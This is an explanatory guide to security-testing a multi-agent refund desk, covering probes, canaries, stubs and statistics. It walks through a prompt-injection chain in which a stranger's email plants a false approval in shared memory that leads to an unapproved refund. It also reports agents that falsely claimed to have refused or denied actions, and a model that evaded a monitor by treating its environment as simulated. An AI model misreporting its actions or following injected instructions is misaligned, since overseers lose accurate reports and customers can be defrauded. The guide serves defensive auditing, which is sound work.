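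An auditor's computer is a valuable target because it may hold the client's passwords and a list of unrepaired weaknesses. On the refund desk, if the testing tool reads customers' emails, an attacker could reach it by sending one, without controlling the shop's servers. Pasquini and colleagues recommend designing these tools assuming that the model will behave maliciously, and limiting what it can reach. For an audit, that means running the tool on a separate machine with short-lived credentials and no access to other clients' files.

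### Rules of engagement

The standard model for rules of engagement is the template in NIST SP 800-115, a guide by Scarfone and colleagues. The *Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES), written by a group of practitioners, covers similar material. Both predate today's agents, so an auditor has to add to them. In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and containment requirements for frontier models. For a private audit like the refund desk's, the contract sets most of the limits.

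Before testing starts, someone with authority over the system has to approve it in writing. The SP 800-115 template includes a signature page so that the accountable people know their responsibilities. The shop's head of customer service may be able to authorise test emails but not tests of the payment account, in which case the finance director also needs to sign.

The scope lists what the auditor may test and what is off limits. For conventional systems, this is mainly a list of network addresses and applications. For the refund desk, it should also name the four agents, their tools, the shared memory and the test accounts. If the auditor uses an AI testing tool, the auditor should give it the scope too. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

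The rules forbid some actions even inside the scope. At the shop these would include moving money, deleting records, writing to real customers and flooding the desk with messages. Bug-bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers who report flaws, usually set similar limits and require researchers to use their own accounts. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) disclosure-policy template for federal agencies allows researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as they need to confirm it. They may not use the flaw to extract data or move to other systems.

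A written ban isn't enough for an agent, though it may be for a human tester. ZwillGen warns that an instruction is not an enforceable boundary if the agent can reinterpret or change it, and the fading reminders in Anthropic's experiments support this warning. The shop should therefore also set the refund limit for test accounts to zero in the payment software.

The shop cannot give permission on behalf of other companies. Its email host, payment processor and model supplier each have their own terms, and PTES tells testers to check such third parties before starting. Apart from the legal issue, a model supplier that sees a stream of hostile prompts from the shop's account might suspend the account, which would take the refund desk offline.

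SP 800-115 covers how testers collect, store, transmit and destroy data. The simplest protection is to collect less. One order number with the name blacked out can be enough to prove that the records agent discloses orders. The rules should also list which AI services may process the evidence, since pasting a log into a chatbot sends it to another company.

Stop conditions define what ends the test and who can end it. The CISA template requires researchers who encounter sensitive data to stop testing and report it. For the refund desk, other triggers might be any payment request from a test case, any message to an address outside the test accounts, or a test note appearing in a real customer's case. A good model is OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

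The triggers should depend on what can be observed from outside, such as network traffic or the payment log. A new monitor that Anthropic tried on the records of the Mythos 5 incident missed the attack because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. An automated tester should also have a working command for giving up. The early version of Opus 4.6 lacked one and tried to abandon its task eight times.

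Emergency contacts need to be people who can act. The SP 800-115 template asks for a quick-reference chain of command and a plan in case a test harms the system or a real attacker appears during it. At the shop, someone on the list must be able to switch off the payments agent at two in the morning. The list should also cover outside companies, because finding the right person after an accident takes time. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations three days after identifying the first three cases, and at the end of July it was still trying to reach one of them.

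To return the system to its earlier state after a test, PTES requires testers to document every change, reverse it where possible and give the client the list. With agents, the list has to include notes in memory, summaries that other agents made from those notes, scheduled tasks and saved links. The auditor should save the evidence before deleting anything, then search the memory again a few days later in case an agent has rewritten a note. Clean-up doesn't fix the weakness that left the traces. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected service in early July, the rebuild wiped the agents' message board, but the agents had built another by July 8.

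### Legal protection for outside researchers

The signed agreement is a hired auditor's main protection. A researcher who tests a company's agents uninvited may be breaking computer-crime law and depends on a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith.

In the United States, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors in May 2022 not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. The research has to aim at finding or fixing security flaws and be carried out in a way designed to avoid harm. This policy does not bind state prosecutors, foreign authorities or companies that want to sue. It is also hard to apply to some AI research, because getting an agent to treat some customers unfairly may not count as a security matter in the way that getting it to leak a password clearly does.

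Copyright law hasn't closed this gap. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research into the trustworthiness of generative AI from the law against bypassing digital locks. The US Copyright Office had reasoned that this law did not cause the researchers' main obstacles, such as suspended accounts.

Companies can fill part of the gap themselves. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes, published a safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to grant limited exemptions from conflicting terms of service. It covers only systems the company owns or controls. If the refund shop adopted it, a researcher could test the intake agent but would have no protection against the shop's email host.

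No safe harbour of this kind clearly settles what happens when a researcher follows the rules but their AI tool breaks them. Until the law is clearer, it would be unwise to let such a tool run unattended on someone else's system.

### Testing the live system or a copy

Many of these risks are smaller if the auditor tests a copy of the system. SP 800-115 allows testers to use a similarly configured non-production system where one exists, or to restrict some techniques to off-hours. On a copy of the refund desk with invented customers and a fake payment service, the auditor could let the payments agent complete a payment.

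But a copy is never quite the same as the live system. The live refund desk has months of notes in its memory, permissions that staff have changed by hand, and perhaps a newer version of the model. The software around a model can also change its behaviour greatly. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A stripped-down copy might therefore make the refund desk look far more dangerous than it is, while a copy with an empty memory could make it look safer than it is.

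A copy also has to be isolated from real systems. The practice environments in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases were supposed to be sealed, and Anthropic now wants evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents that get stuck tend to look for another method. If the copied desk's fake payment service only returned errors, the payments agent might try emailing the real finance team. It would be safer for the fake service to accept the request, record it and report success.

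For the refund desk, the auditor should first use the copy for any test that could change data or trigger a payment. The auditor can then compare the copy's prompts, permissions and model version with those of the live desk, which requires only reading. If they match, a result from the copy probably holds for the live desk. Otherwise, the auditor may need to run a small test on the live desk, using a test account while someone watches the payment log.

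## How do read-only and flag-setting probes work?

A probe is a single test action with a stated question and a stated check, called the oracle, that determines the answer. A read-only probe observes or retrieves something and should change nothing. A flag-setting probe leaves a harmless, recognisable and removable mark as evidence that a boundary failed. Auditors usually begin with the probes that affect the system least, and use more intrusive ones only when those can't answer the question. The table lists six kinds of probe, from least to most intrusive.

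| Probe | Question | Oracle | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration review | Which agents can do what, and who can reach them? | Settings and permission lists | Copies of the settings, perhaps with passwords |
| Reading logs and traces | What have the agents already done? | Records that the agents cannot edit | Copies of customers' data |
| Asking for a canary record | Will an agent show someone a record that isn't theirs? | The record's unique string in the reply | The fake record, and copies in logs and memory |
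| Tracing a canary string | Where does a piece of text travel? | A search of every message, store and log | Copies wherever the string went |
| Setting a flag | Can an outsider's text make an agent change something? | The changed file, memory entry or account | The flag, and anything agents derived from it |
| Stub or dry run | What would the agent ask the tool to do? | The recorded request | Notes and emails that treat the action as done |

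### Reviewing configuration and permissions

Without running any agent, the auditor reads each one's instructions, tool list and credentials, and records who can send it messages and who can write to its memory. ZwillGen reports that this step often shows an agent can do more than the product team intended. For example, the ability to run one limited command, added for convenience, may become a general-purpose capability when the agent combines it with other tools.

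OpenClaw, the framework behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, has a command for security reviews, `openclaw security audit`. According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, the plain command only reads settings and files, and does not load the plugins' own security checks. With `--deep`, it also runs live checks on the Gateway, OpenClaw's central server process. With `--fix`, it changes the system, for example by restricting open group chats to approved senders and tightening file permissions. An auditor who has promised a read-only review should use the plain command and record exactly what they ran.

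One of its checks reports set-ups where two or more agents can see every session and contact each other without a list of permitted partners. This is normally an information notice, but it becomes a warning when there are signs that the agents have different levels of trust, for instance when one runs in a sandbox. Owners can suppress findings they have accepted. The normal list then omits these findings, so an auditor should ask for the JSON output, which still includes them.

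A configuration review proves that the settings allow a path, but not that an agent will take it. On the refund desk, it would show that the intake agent can write to the shared memory and that the orchestrator reads from it. To clean up, the auditor only has to delete the copied settings once the evidence is safely stored.

### Reading logs and traces

A trace is the record of one task, including the prompts, the messages between agents, and the tool calls with their results. An auditor can read it to see what the agents did with real traffic, without sending them anything new.

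At the refund desk, the auditor could list every memory note that mentions an approval and check each one for a matching entry in the system where supervisors record approvals. A note without a match would prove that an unsupported approval has entered the memory at least once, but it would not show why, since a clerk might have approved the refund by phone. Finding no such notes would prove little, because perhaps nobody has tried the attack yet.

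Logs that the tools write are better evidence than an agent's description of its work. The auditor should read them on the shop's own systems where possible, export only the fields needed for the finding, and delete the exports afterwards.

### Asking for a planted record

A canary is a unique planted string or record whose later appearance shows where data travelled. The idea is older than AI agents. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) cites work from 2003 on honeytokens, which are planted secrets that reveal a break-in when someone uses them.

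To test the refund desk, the auditor sets up a fictional customer with one order and a made-up delivery address, then asks about that order from a different test customer's account. If the reply contains the address, the desk has disclosed one customer's record to another. This proves that the ownership check failed for that request, though other records may be better protected.

A planted password that opens nothing is a safer thing for the auditor to ask for than a real customer's order. Reading the order would itself breach the customer's confidentiality, and deleting it afterwards may not be enough. *PRISM* (2026) points out that once a secret enters a context that several agents share, it can pass between them and reappear later in the work.

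The canary has to be stored with the real records. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, an experiment that traced leaks between users to a search over one pooled memory. Separating the users' entries, filtering them by owner, or checking the owner of each result could block the leak. A canary in a separate test database would not reveal this fault, because the search would never reach that database.

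The test customer's own records can also affect the result. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tested agents with a shared memory in simulated apps with 99 users. The agents used another person's login details mainly when the memory held none for the current user and only one set that looked like the user's own. The misuse nearly disappeared when the memory also held the user's own details. An auditor who gives the test customer a complete set of records could therefore miss a real leak.

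To clean up, the auditor deletes the fake record and then searches the logs, memories and summaries for its unique string.

### Following a canary through the agents

The auditor can also put a canary string into an ordinary message that doesn't ask the agents to do anything unusual, and watch where the string appears. If a string from a customer's email turns up in the payments agent's prompt, text from strangers can reach that agent. This doesn't show that the agent would follow an instruction that arrived the same way.

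Checking only the final reply would miss most of this movement. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent. The benchmark can record seven channels: final outputs, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs and saved files. Across 4,979 runs with five models, sensitive data leaked through messages between agents in 68.8 per cent of cases and through final outputs in 27.2 per cent. These are not rates of disclosure to outsiders, because the paper counts any sensitive data that the task did not require as a leak, even if it stayed inside the organisation. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

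A canary is easy to recognise if an agent copies it exactly, but agents often paraphrase. When El Yagoubi and colleagues tested their detection methods, searching for exact strings produced no false alarms but caught only 8 per cent of leaks. This was partly because the planted data included ordinary facts as well as unique strings. When they added a search for standard formats, such as card numbers, and a language model to judge meaning, they caught 93 per cent of leaks, with some false alarms.

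An auditor can make a canary more likely to survive paraphrasing by choosing something that agents have a reason to copy exactly, such as an order number. The auditor can also plant an unusual fact, for example that the parcel contained a left-handed ukulele, and read the messages for any version of it. A search for the exact string will miss paraphrases during clean-up as well as detection, so the auditor has to read every memory entry that the test case produced.

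### Setting a harmless flag

Tracing shows that text can reach an agent, and auditors use a flag to test whether that text can also make the agent change something. The flag may be an empty file with a unique name, a code in an unused field of a test account, or a short memory entry. If it appears only when an outsider's text includes instructions to set it, the auditor has proved that outsiders can cause that particular change. Whether they could cause a more harmful change depends on what else the same permissions allow.

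Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* to test whether agents would run untrusted code. They gave each agent a simple data task in a folder containing a planted Python file with the same name as a standard library. If the agent's program loaded the planted file instead of the real library, the file wrote a harmless marker to disk and then passed control to the real library, so the task continued normally. The marker proved that the planted code had run, and an attacker's code in its place could have done anything the program had permission to do.

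A flag in a file usually has no effect after the test. A flag in shared memory is riskier because other agents may read it as information or advice. *The Memory Trap* (2026) studied memories formed during harmless interactions. In one example, a user told an agent to go ahead with a routine clean-up without checking, and the agent saved a note not to ask for confirmation. In a later session, the agent routed a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Filters for malicious content would not catch such a note because it contains nothing malicious.

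A flag in a live system's memory should not read like a preference, a rule or an approval. It should name only the test case and, if the software allows it, expire automatically. This makes the probe a safer but weaker test, since an agent that stores a meaningless code might still refuse to store a false approval. The more realistic test, which uses a false approval, should be run on a copy of the system.

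To remove a flag, the auditor deletes it along with any summary, task or message that an agent created from it.

### Replacing a tool with a stub or a dry run

Some actions are too harmful to perform even once. For these, the auditor can replace the tool with a stub, a small program that accepts the same requests, records them and returns a prepared reply without carrying them out. A dry run instead uses the real tool in a mode that checks a request without executing it. Unlike a stub, a dry run can show whether the real software would reject the request, but it depends on the supplier having built that mode correctly.

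Either method proves that the agent would send a particular request with particular details, but a stub does not prove that the real service would accept it.

The auditor can leave read-only tools running and replace only the tools that change something. *Gecko* (2026) ran the read-only tools against a benchmark's real database and simulated the rest. In its retail test, 6 of the 13 tools were read-only. On the refund desk, the records agent could look up orders as usual while a stub replaced the refund tool.

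Two methods from 2023 show how this practice developed. ToolEmu used a language model to simulate tools' replies, without calling real services. The other method let agents act on the real internet under supervision. In *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) built a monitor for AutoGPT, an early open-source agent. A second model, GPT-3.5, scored each proposed internet or file action from 0 to 100 before it ran, and stopped the test if the score was too low. The aim was to prevent irreversible harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

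On the researchers' test set, the monitor caught 98.3 per cent of unsafe or off-task outputs, and 82.1 per cent of its alarms were correct. But the set contained only 57 different bad outputs, all written by the researchers. Even a small share of missed actions would be too many for a payment system. Live monitoring is useful as a second safeguard, but it does not make a dangerous action safe to attempt.

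Newer test environments keep track of what the agent has changed. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built *ClawsBench*, which contains working imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other office services, each with a database that testers can save and restore. They found and fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug by comparing the imitations with replies recorded from real accounts. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs real tools on artificial material, including inboxes, web pages and virtual financial accounts.

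Language models still write tool replies in some tests. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) used them to imitate 281 tools from a production catalogue, because live tools limit the number of requests and could change real customers' data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made such replies much more realistic for coding agents at OpenAI. They gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. Another model then compared a real run with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6 per cent of the time without these aids and 49.5 per cent with them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

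The stub's reply needs to be realistic because it affects what the agent does next. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared real tools with imitations based only on the tools' documentation. The imitations often rejected valid but complicated requests and gave generic errors instead of the real server's specific ones. If a stub wrongly rejected a payment in this way, the test would not show what the agent does when a payment succeeds.

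An agent may also behave differently if it recognises the stub as part of a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24 per cent of hazardous episodes where it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. But Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, think that recognising the simulation may have contributed to some of the model's forbidden actions. Testing with a stub could therefore underestimate or overestimate how often an agent acts unsafely. The auditor should check the trace for remarks about a test or a fake tool, though their absence doesn't prove that the agent noticed nothing.

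After a test with a stub, the agents' notes may say that a refund went out, and an agent may have drafted an email telling the customer. The auditor has to remove both. On a live system, the auditor must also confirm that the real tool is back in place. Otherwise, the agents would keep promising customers refunds that never arrive.

### Why the oracle should be system state

An agent may answer falsely when asked what it did, as some did in *Agents of Chaos*. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models in 90 trials, and the planted code ran in 62 of them. Only 13 of those 62 ended with a report that mentioned the problem. Three of the 13 reports denied that the code had run, including one from a trial in which independent logs recorded 19 executions.

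*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) found the same problem in simulated business software. One task required the agent to wait for board approval before making a change. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the change but declared that it had refused. A person or model grading the transcript would have counted those runs as safe. The other models rarely or never did this, but an auditor can't tell in advance which agents will.

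A report can also be wrong because the agent's own check succeeded only briefly. In one test in *Incident-Arena* (2026), a hidden process restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent reported success in 11 of 17 runs. Each time, its attempt to write to the database had worked in the short gap before the fault returned. Checks of the database's actual condition caught all 11 false reports.

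*From Assistant to Agent* (2026) found that AI penetration-testing tools may also treat weak evidence as success, and it recommends a separate check before they mark a task complete. Ordinary code should test whatever it can, and a language model should judge only the rest. An auditor who uses such a tool should confirm its findings independently.

Evidence that an agent started an action is not enough either. *Your Harness is Not Secure* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents began carrying out a malicious request and how often they achieved its effect. A basic agent using GPT-4o began 92 per cent of one group of tasks but succeeded in 51 per cent. The researchers confirmed success with fixed commands. Some ran in a separate session, for example to check whether a file was gone. Others ran in the agent's own session, because temporary files and running processes may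 be visible only there.

The oracle should cover more than the field being tested. In Khurdi's approval task, three models caused damage in 20 runs, and in 18 of them the models changed descriptions, notes or plans but not the status field. The software's built-in checks covered only the status field and passed all 18. *Whose Credential Is It?* reports 29 runs that passed the official check even though the agent had used another user's access token. The oracle should therefore compare other customers' records too.

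The final state can also be misleading. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, agents deleted the marker in six trials and overwrote it in four. In another trial, an agent wrote its own report to the marker's location although the planted code had never run. The researchers could distinguish these cases because a monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the files. At the refund desk, the database's change log could provide the same record, as long as no agent can edit it.

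An agent's reply is a good way to judge whether a probe succeeded when the reply is itself the harm, such as when it contains a canary address. For other probes, the reply is useful mainly for explaining what happened.

### The procedure

1. **Take a snapshot.** The auditor saves the memory, the database, scheduled tasks and the agents' settings. Settings matter because a hijacked agent may be able to change them. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists one in OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.23 that let a compromised model make unsafe changes that survived a restart.

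2. **Create a unique marker.** Each run gets a new random code, so that a leftover from an earlier run can't count as a success. The code shouldn't contain words such as "test" or "canary", which might reveal the purpose. The auditor and the shop keep a list of the codes so that staff can identify them.

3. **Do a control run.** The auditor sends the same message without the part under test. If the flag still appears, something else is causing it. The control also shows what changes anyway. In Khurdi's software, only timestamps differed between identical replays, so the comparison could ignore them.

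4. **Run the probe.** The auditor changes only one thing from the control and saves the prompts, tool calls, messages and times.

5. **Compare the states.** The auditor compares the result with the snapshot and looks for both the flag and unexpected changes. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives two rules for checking an agent's work that also suit a probe. There must be evidence that the change took place during the run, because an agent may claim success for something that was already true. Protected fields must also still have their old values.

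6. **Clean up.** On a copy, the auditor restores the snapshot. On a live system this would erase real customers' activity since the test began, so the auditor reverses only the changes that the test caused.

7. **Check the clean-up.** The auditor searches for the marker, reads all entries from the test case for paraphrases, and compares the settings with the snapshot. Repeating the control run then shows whether the agents behave as they did before.

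One successful probe shows that a weakness exists. Agents can behave differently from run to run, so auditors normally repeat steps 2 to 7 several times before estimating how often the probe succeeds.

### Four probes on the refund desk

The auditor works on a copy of the refund desk with invented customers. The copy's memory contains notes from the live desk with personal details removed, and a stub replaces the refund tool. The auditor tests the links one at a time, running each of the first three 20 times. Each run starts from a saved state in which the previous link has already succeeded. The results below are invented.

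The first probe tests whether the intake agent follows instructions in a stranger's email. A test customer writes about a late parcel and also tells the agent to put a random code in the case's reference field. The agent's own instructions give it no reason to use that field. The oracle is the field in the case database. In the control runs, the email contains a code but no instruction about it, and the field stays empty. With the instruction, the code appears in the field in 18 of 20 runs. This shows that the agent follows instructions from strangers, at least harmless ones.

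The second probe tests whether the intake agent, once steered, will put a false approval in the shared memory. It starts from a saved state in which the agent has just followed the first email. A further message from the customer is meant to make the agent record that a supervisor has approved a refund on an invented order. The auditor decides beforehand that the probe succeeds only if the memory contains a new note that presents the approval as a fact. A note that the customer claims to have an approval does not count. The agent writes the false note in 10 of 20 runs. In some of the others, it correctly records the approval as the customer's claim, which suggests that a possible fix is for the software to attach the source to every note.

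For the third probe, the memory already contains a false note from one of those ten successful runs. The test customer asks an ordinary question about the order, and the auditor checks whether the orchestrator tells the payments agent to issue the refund. The copy's messaging software records the orchestrator's message but does not deliver it. The recorded message is the oracle, because sending it is the effect the probe tests for. The orchestrator sends this message in 8 of 20 runs with the false note and in none of the control runs, which leave the note out.

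In the fourth probe, the auditor delivers one of the recorded messages to the payments agent. The agent looks up the invented order in the copied database and calls the refund tool. The stub records a request for $40 on that order and returns the payment service's usual success reply. The supervisors' system contains no matching approval, so the agent requested the refund based only on the orchestrator's message. The payment company's records show no transaction. This single run shows that the agent can request an unapproved refund, but not how often it would do so or whether the payment company would have accepted the request.

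Testing the links separately shows which links need fixing and gives the later ones more trials. If the auditor had instead sent 20 emails through the whole desk, only about nine would have reached the third link at these rates. But no single email has gone through the complete chain, from the intake agent to the stub.

On the live desk, the auditor could safely repeat the first probe using a test customer's case. The second probe would be riskier, because a real agent might act on the false approval before the auditor removed it. A safer version would ask for a note containing only a code, but it would not show whether the live agent would record an approval.

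After the last run, the auditor restores the copy and checks its settings and memory against the first snapshot. The language model provider may still hold the test prompts and accompanying notes, so the shop has to ask how long the provider keeps them.

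## How much does a probe's result prove?

In the refund desk's third probe, the orchestrator requested an unapproved refund in 8 of 20 runs. All 20 runs began with the false note in memory and used the same customer message. At that rate, an auditor who ran the probe only once would have had a 60 per cent chance of seeing no such request.

One successful probe shows that the weakness exists, as long as the oracle is sound. A probe that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the weakness is absent, because the attack might work on the next run or with other wording, or it might have had an effect that the oracle did not check for.

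### MobileCybench: what a silent probe covers

In *MOBILECYBENCH*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack 13 Android apps and used 495 probes to decide which attacks worked. Each agent submitted either a malicious app for the victim's phone or a script that used an ordinary account on the app's server. The researchers replayed the attack on a fresh copy of the system and then ran the probes, which the agent had never seen.

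Each probe is a program that checks one security property, a condition that must hold against an attacker with given privileges. To write a probe, the researchers named the property, worked out what observable effect a violation would have, and wrote a check that compares trusted data with a known starting value. For example, Home Assistant, a home-automation system, can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home, so only Home Assistant's own app should be able to report the phone's location. The probe for this property checks whether the location on the server has changed. It detected a violation when one agent built an app that broadcast a false location, using a previously unreported flaw (now CVE-2026-54318).

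MobileCybench accepts an attacker's own success message or marker file as proof only if trusted data has also changed. The refund desk could use a similar probe that checks, after any test, whether every refund request has a matching approval in the supervisors' system. This would catch routes to a payment that the auditor had not thought of.

To look for false alarms, Zhang and colleagues replayed an "attack" that did nothing. No probe fired in any of the 13 runs with a malicious app or the 12 with a remote script, but they ran each combination only once, so they could have missed a rare false alarm. To look for missed attacks, they replayed 24 exploits they already had, and 19 set off a probe designed for that app. One of the other five needed a live victim to open something. The remaining four had real effects, but either no probe checked where they occurred or there was no starting value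 for comparison. The researchers therefore say that when no probe fires, it means only that no checked property failed, not that the app is secure.

The study also used generic probes for crashes, leaked planted secrets and altered planted records. None of these fired in the 80 successful malicious-app runs, the only successful runs that used them. An auditor who relied only on planted secrets would have missed all 80 attacks. Designing the properties and probes took about 30 hours per app, which seems reasonable for an audit of one important system.

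### Attack success rates and confidence bounds

The refund desk's third probe succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts, which is an attack success rate of 40 per cent as defined in *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for multi-agent systems.

Suppose that none of the attempts had succeeded. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the result still allows at 95 per cent confidence, the auditor sets this chance to 5 per cent and solves for p:

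p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs with no success | Highest true rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer when there are about 20 runs or more. The 14 per cent is an upper limit, not an estimate. If the true rate were that high, 20 failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty.

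When some attempts succeed, a Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate. It works better for small samples than the usual textbook formula. Two studies of defences for agents, *PACE* (2026) and *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), use it. The 95 per cent intervals for the refund desk are 70 to 97 per cent for steering the intake agent (18 of 20), 30 to 70 per cent for the false note (10 of 20), and 22 to 61 per cent for the orchestrator's request (8 of 20). The auditor can say that the intake agent usually follows a stranger's harmless instruction, but can't say whether the false note or the orchestrator's request succeeds more often.

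One run of a probe is not enough, even with the model's temperature (the randomness of its output) set to zero, because *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* found that repeated calls could still differ. Testing 20 small variations on one email is also not the same as running 20 independent tests. When several attacks share a task, *PACE* treats the task as the unit for calculating uncertainty.

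An audit needs a separate count of runs that break down. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an attack success rate of only 3.2 per cent because a spending limit had cut its runs short. Counting such runs as failed attacks would make the system look safer than it is.

### Retries

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. If an attack works 18 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86 per cent.

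*The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts this measure with a stricter one, which counts an attack as successful only if every attempt works. If someone picks three of the refund desk's 20 orchestrator runs at random, the chance that all three succeeded is about 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one did is about 81 per cent. A thief needs only one refund, so the shop should use the 81 per cent figure. The stricter measure would matter more if a single failed attempt alerted the staff.

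The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, repeatedly tried five hijacking tasks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that making 25 attempts at each task raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. If the attempts had been independent, with a 57 per cent chance of success on every task, the rate would have reached almost 100 per cent. Some tasks were evidently much harder than the average suggests, so auditors should apply the retry formula to each attack separately. Reporting separate rates also prevents a frequent but trivial success, such as sending a harmless email, from hiding a rare but serious one.

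### Markers that appear without the attack

A random code is very unlikely to turn up by accident, but an agent may write it for an innocent reason, which the control runs should reveal. There should be about as many control runs as attack runs.

Suppose the auditor did 20 control runs for the third probe. If the false note made no difference, all eight refund requests would fall in the runs with the note only about once in 600 times. Two requests with the note and none without it would be much weaker evidence, since chance would produce that split about one time in four.

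### A language model as judge

Some results depend on judging text, such as whether a note presents an approval as a fact or as the customer's claim. Testers often use a language model as the judge, and the choice of judge can change the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how often harmful requests succeeded when repeated unchanged. The measured success rate was 100 per cent when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50 per cent when a language model graded the answers, and 42 per cent in an informal manual review.

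*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared model judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges often did little better than chance under attack conditions. The test was hard because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. The judges tested were also older, specialised models. But the study identifies a problem that applies to any judge, which is that each extra attempt is another chance to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one. If a judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless replies, 50 attempts have about a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one false success.

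The best remedy is to check the system's state instead of the text. Where that's impossible, people should review every apparent success in a small audit. In a large one, they can review a random sample of apparent successes to estimate the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real, and multiply the reported success rate by it. A reported rate of 30 per cent and a precision of 80 per cent give a corrected rate of 24 per cent. This corrects for false alarms but not for successes the judge missed, so reviewers should also sample the runs it counted as failures.

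### Agents that recognise a test

How often agents suspect a test may depend on the task. In *SayDo*, the robot-control study, models voiced this suspicion in 19 per cent of single-turn hazardous episodes with visible reasoning, but in 6 per cent of those where the model went on to control the robot.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations can make models behave more safely even if they never mention it. The studies it reviews differ on how much the awareness itself matters. In one study, adding or removing reasoning about being evaluated changed how often models acted covertly, but in another it had at most small effects on their answers.

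The auditor can reduce the problem by writing test emails that resemble the shop's real mail in length, tone and detail. The auditor can also repeat the first probe on the live desk and compare the results. If the intake agent followed the instruction in 18 of 20 runs on the copy but only 5 of 20 on the live desk, the auditor should not assume that the copy's other results apply there.

Small details of a test can also stop an attack without the agent recognising anything. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a simulated tool returned the message "Task complete", and the model stopped before the step where it would have leaked data, which looked exactly like safe behaviour. The auditor should keep the simulated tool's replies realistic and read some of the runs that produced no finding to see where they ended.

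### Fixed probes and attackers who adapt

A fixed set of probes measures resistance only to those probes, but an attacker can keep changing an attack until it works. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted older ones well. On tasks not used during development, the best new attack had a success rate of 81 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the best existing attack.

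That model dates from 2024, but later work supports the same conclusion. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes an agent that revised each attack up to 50 times. It succeeded on 79.2 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a public prompt-injection benchmark, compared with 41.5 per cent for ready-made attacks. But persistence doesn't always help. Some agents became more cautious when Li and colleagues used evolving attacks in AgentCanary.

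A probe's result also depends on where the hostile text enters the system. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put the same hostile content into either a tool's output or its description. Switching between the two reversed the order of 44.9 per cent of the pairs of models they compared. At the refund desk, the auditor should test the body of an email, its attachments and the notes on an order, because a good result for one is weak evidence about the others.

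An attack's success during development can be misleading. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that keeps an explanation of why each attack works. When they removed the part that reviewed these explanations, success during development fell only from 74.0 to 72.5 per cent, but success on new cases fell by 17.8 percentage points. To avoid being misled, auditors can set a fixed budget for improving the attack, then measure the final version in fresh runs on cases not used to develop it.

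No audit can try as many attacks as outsiders can. In one public competition that CAISI helped analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models.

### Updates after the audit

An audit describes a system as it was during the test. Later updates can change the result in either direction. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that attack success fell with one new model and then rose above its earlier level after a minor release. The effect of changes to the surrounding software can also depend on the model. When *ASEval* (2026) repeated its tests on a newer version of OpenClaw with stronger protections, results improved modestly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash but did not improve with Qwen3.5-35B.

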